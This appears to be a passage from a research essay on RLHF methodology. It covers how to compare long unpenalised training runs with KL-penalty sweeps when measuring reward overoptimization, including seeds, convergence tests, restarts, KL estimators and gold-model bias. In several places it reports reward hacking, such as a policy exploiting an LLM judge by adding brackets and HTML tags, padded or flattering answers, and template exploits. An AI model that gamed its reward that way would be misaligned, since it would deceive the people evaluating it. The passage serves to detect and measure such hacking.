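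Their seeds also changed the reference policy and the reward model. For the 2.8-billion-parameter reward models, the standard deviation of the scores varied by about 15% between seeds, so the same β gave a KL penalty of different strength relative to the reward. To test whether the charts agree for one reward model, a researcher should keep that model fixed and vary only the seed of the reinforcement learning run.

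*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used three seeds for its main PPO charts and one for the rest because the variance seemed low. This is a reasonable way to save compute, but variance may differ between settings. Li and colleagues trained their small multiplication model with sampled answers and ten seeds. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, the share of accepted wrong answers fell by 10.3 ± 0.4 percentage points. When all problems had the same one, the share rose by 66.3 ± 7.9 points. The spread was about 20 times larger in the setting where the exploit took over, so a researcher who measures the spread before the peak may badly underestimate it afterwards.

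Brown and colleagues could not run many repeats, and they drew their end-of-run charts with Gaussian smoothing, which averages neighbouring points. Smoothing makes the trend easier to see but hides the spread between neighbouring runs, which is the best available clue to the noise when each β has only one run. They also had a language model compare their algorithm's answers with PPO's on 32 prompts per coefficient, showing it each pair in both orders. The 64 verdicts are not independent, because each pair is judged twice. Near a 50% win rate, the standard error is about 6 percentage points if all the verdicts are treated as independent, and about 9 if the two orders always agree.

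### Fitting curves

A fitted formula can help if it is tested on runs it was not fitted to. A researcher could fit the formula of Gao and colleagues to three long runs, then use it to predict the fourth long run and the sweep runs. If its error on the sweep runs is no larger than its error on the fourth long run, there is no evidence that the methods differ.

The formula is unreliable near the reference policy, so interpolating between checkpoints is safer there. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which removes the infinite slope at d = 0, but the new form extrapolated substantially worse.

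### Has a sweep run converged?

Researchers usually check that the curves are flat. Over the last fifth of the run, KL distance, proxy reward and gold reward should each change by less than the difference the researcher hopes to detect. The learning rate must stay constant during this period, because a rate that decays to zero will flatten any curve.

A flat curve is necessary but can mislead when a rare exploit is still spreading, so it helps to continue at least one run to twice its length. Repeating runs with new seeds doesn't replace this check. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies from new seeds on corrected reward functions for simulated traffic, glucose monitoring and pandemic control, and the policies for all three tasks still did nearly as well as possible. But in the glucose task, performance deteriorated when training lasted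 much longer than it had while the reward was being corrected.

The size of the gradient may give an earlier warning. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with a language model as the judge, the gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and HTML tags. The signal could fail if the policy settles at a wrong but flat optimum, where the gradient is small.

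The comparison can also show that a sweep run hasn't converged, because a converged run should have the highest proxy reward possible at its KL distance from the initial policy. If a checkpoint of the unpenalised run has a clearly higher proxy reward than a sweep run at the same distance, the sweep run is unfinished or stuck, unless the measurements are wrong.

A researcher can also compare repeated runs at the same β against the same reward model. If two seeds at β = 0.05 differ by 0.2 in the penalised objective, the lower one is 0.2/β, or 4 nats, farther from the tilted policy, so at least that run has not converged. This may have happened to Huang and colleagues. Their two runs with bad summaries had the higher objective, so the runs with good-looking summaries may not have converged, although the runs used different reward models, which makes the comparison inexact.

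### Restarting from an overoptimized checkpoint

A stronger test is to train two runs at the same β from different starting points. One starts from the reference policy, as usual. The other starts from a late checkpoint of the unpenalised run, when the policy already uses many exploits, and gets a new optimiser state and value network. Both runs compute the KL penalty against the original reference policy.

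In the ideal training described earlier, a run that starts at tilt s₀ has the following tilt at time t:

s(t) = 1/β + (s₀ − 1/β) · exp(−βt)

With β = 1, a run restarted from a tilt of 3 comes down to 1.10 by time 3, while a fresh run reaches 0.95. The target of 1 lies between them, so neither run can be further from it than the gap between them, 0.15. Real runs may leave the shared curve, but if the gap doesn't close, at least one of them hasn't converged.

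The restart also tests whether an exploit outlasts the conditions that produced it. For this test, the researcher chooses a β at which the fresh run shows little of the exploit, then checks whether the restarted run loses it. The researcher can use the penalised objective to help interpret the result.

| Restarted run | Its penalised objective, compared with the fresh run's | Likely explanation |
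|---|---|---|
| Loses the exploit and ends at the same point | Equal | Both runs have converged, and the exploit left no lasting trace |
| Keeps the exploit | Lower | The policy still depends on its history |
| Keeps the exploit | Higher | The exploit is part of the optimum, and the fresh run hadn't found it |

The last row is easy to mistake for memory. In the four-response example at β = 0.5, a fresh run on its long plateau has a penalised objective of 0.43, while the true optimum has 0.49. A restarted run that kept 11% templates would be at the optimum, even though the fresh run looks clean.

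Even a good match isn't conclusive, because both runs may have missed the same rare response. A slow recovery also doesn't prove that earlier training had a permanent effect on the policy. Under the ordinary gradient, an exploit shrinks quickly while it is common but slowly once it is rare, and normal answers that the policy has almost stopped giving take time to return.

Li and colleagues' results offer a check on the method because the correct end point in their task is known. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, a penalty of β = 0.3 kept that answer's share at its starting value, with an average change over ten seeds of zero to three decimal places. Theory predicts this result for a converged run. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, so the converged policy performed worse on this task.

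### Noise on the KL axis

An error in KL distance moves a point sideways on the chart, which matters more where the curve is steeper. The invented gold curve from earlier has α_RL = 0.3 and β_RL = 0.1. If proxy reward is 0.3 times the square root of KL distance, an error of 3 nats at 25 nats changes the matched gold reward by about 0.01 and the matched proxy reward by about 0.09. If the errors differ between methods, the gold curves can therefore appear to agree while the proxy curves appear to differ, much as in the 2022 penalty experiment. Also comparing policies on the steep early part of the gold curve would help expose such an error.

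Two charts can only be laid over each other if they use the same formula for distance, and some papers use a different one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* plots half the squared log-ratio, the k2 formula, which doesn't average to the KL distance. Suppose each of a response's 50 tokens has a log-ratio of 0.4. The ordinary estimate adds these up to get 20 nats. Half the square is 200 if the researcher squares the total, but 4 if they square each token's log-ratio before adding.

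The lower-variance estimator of Amini and colleagues suits this job. They also found that using it for the penalty during training made RLHF more stable and that more of the resulting models achieved the best available trade-off between reward and KL distance. The choice of estimator in training can therefore shift a sweep without changing the run at β = 0, which has no KL penalty. This could produce a real difference between the methods that has little to do with the use of checkpoints.

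### A gold model with the same blind spots

Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' scores are substantially correlated, and one of their examples shows the risk. For a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water, the gold model scored the correct answer, "A sponge", at 0.48 and an answer about potholes at 0.55. The proxy model also scored the pothole answer higher, by a wide margin. If a policy learned to give more answers like that, neither score would reveal the problem.

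Errors that the gold model shares with the reward model can create a difference between the methods or hide one. Suppose the long run produces padded answers, the sweep run produces flattering ones, and both flaws do equal harm. If the gold model also overrates padding, only the sweep run's gold reward falls, and the long run looks better than it is. If padding does more harm than flattery, the same bias can make the two runs look equal.

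Scoring the same answers with several gold models is a partial remedy. Wen and colleagues made ten reward models by reversing different fractions of the training labels, then used each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. That procedure is worth copying, but all ten came from the same language model and the same preference data, so they probably share many errors. Gold models for this test should differ in both, and people should judge at least a sample of answers at the matched points. Wen and colleagues also found that reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality, so a result for one reward model may not hold for another of similar accuracy.

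It also helps to check first that the gold judge and the proxy broadly agree. Huang and colleagues' one-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, while their largest agreed on 77%. If agreement is below half, gold reward may fall from the start, so there would be no peak to compare.

### What a paper should report

Huang and colleagues released checkpoints and training logs for every seed, including the failures, which lets others redo much of the analysis. A paper that claims the two methods agree or disagree should give at least:

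- the β, seed, length and learning-rate schedule of every run, including failed ones, and the test of convergence each sweep run passed
- the formula for the KL penalty and whether it was in the reward or the loss
- the formula for the KL axis, the number of responses behind each estimate and the decoding settings
- proxy reward, gold reward and KL distance for every point, without smoothing, with each run drawn separately
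- the comparison at matched KL distance and at matched proxy reward, with error bars based on runs
- the gold model's base model and training data, and how often it agrees with people on answers from heavily trained policies
- each exploit's share at the matched points, and the threshold that counts as its onset
- the sampled answers, so that others can score them with a different gold model or count an exploit that nobody had noticed
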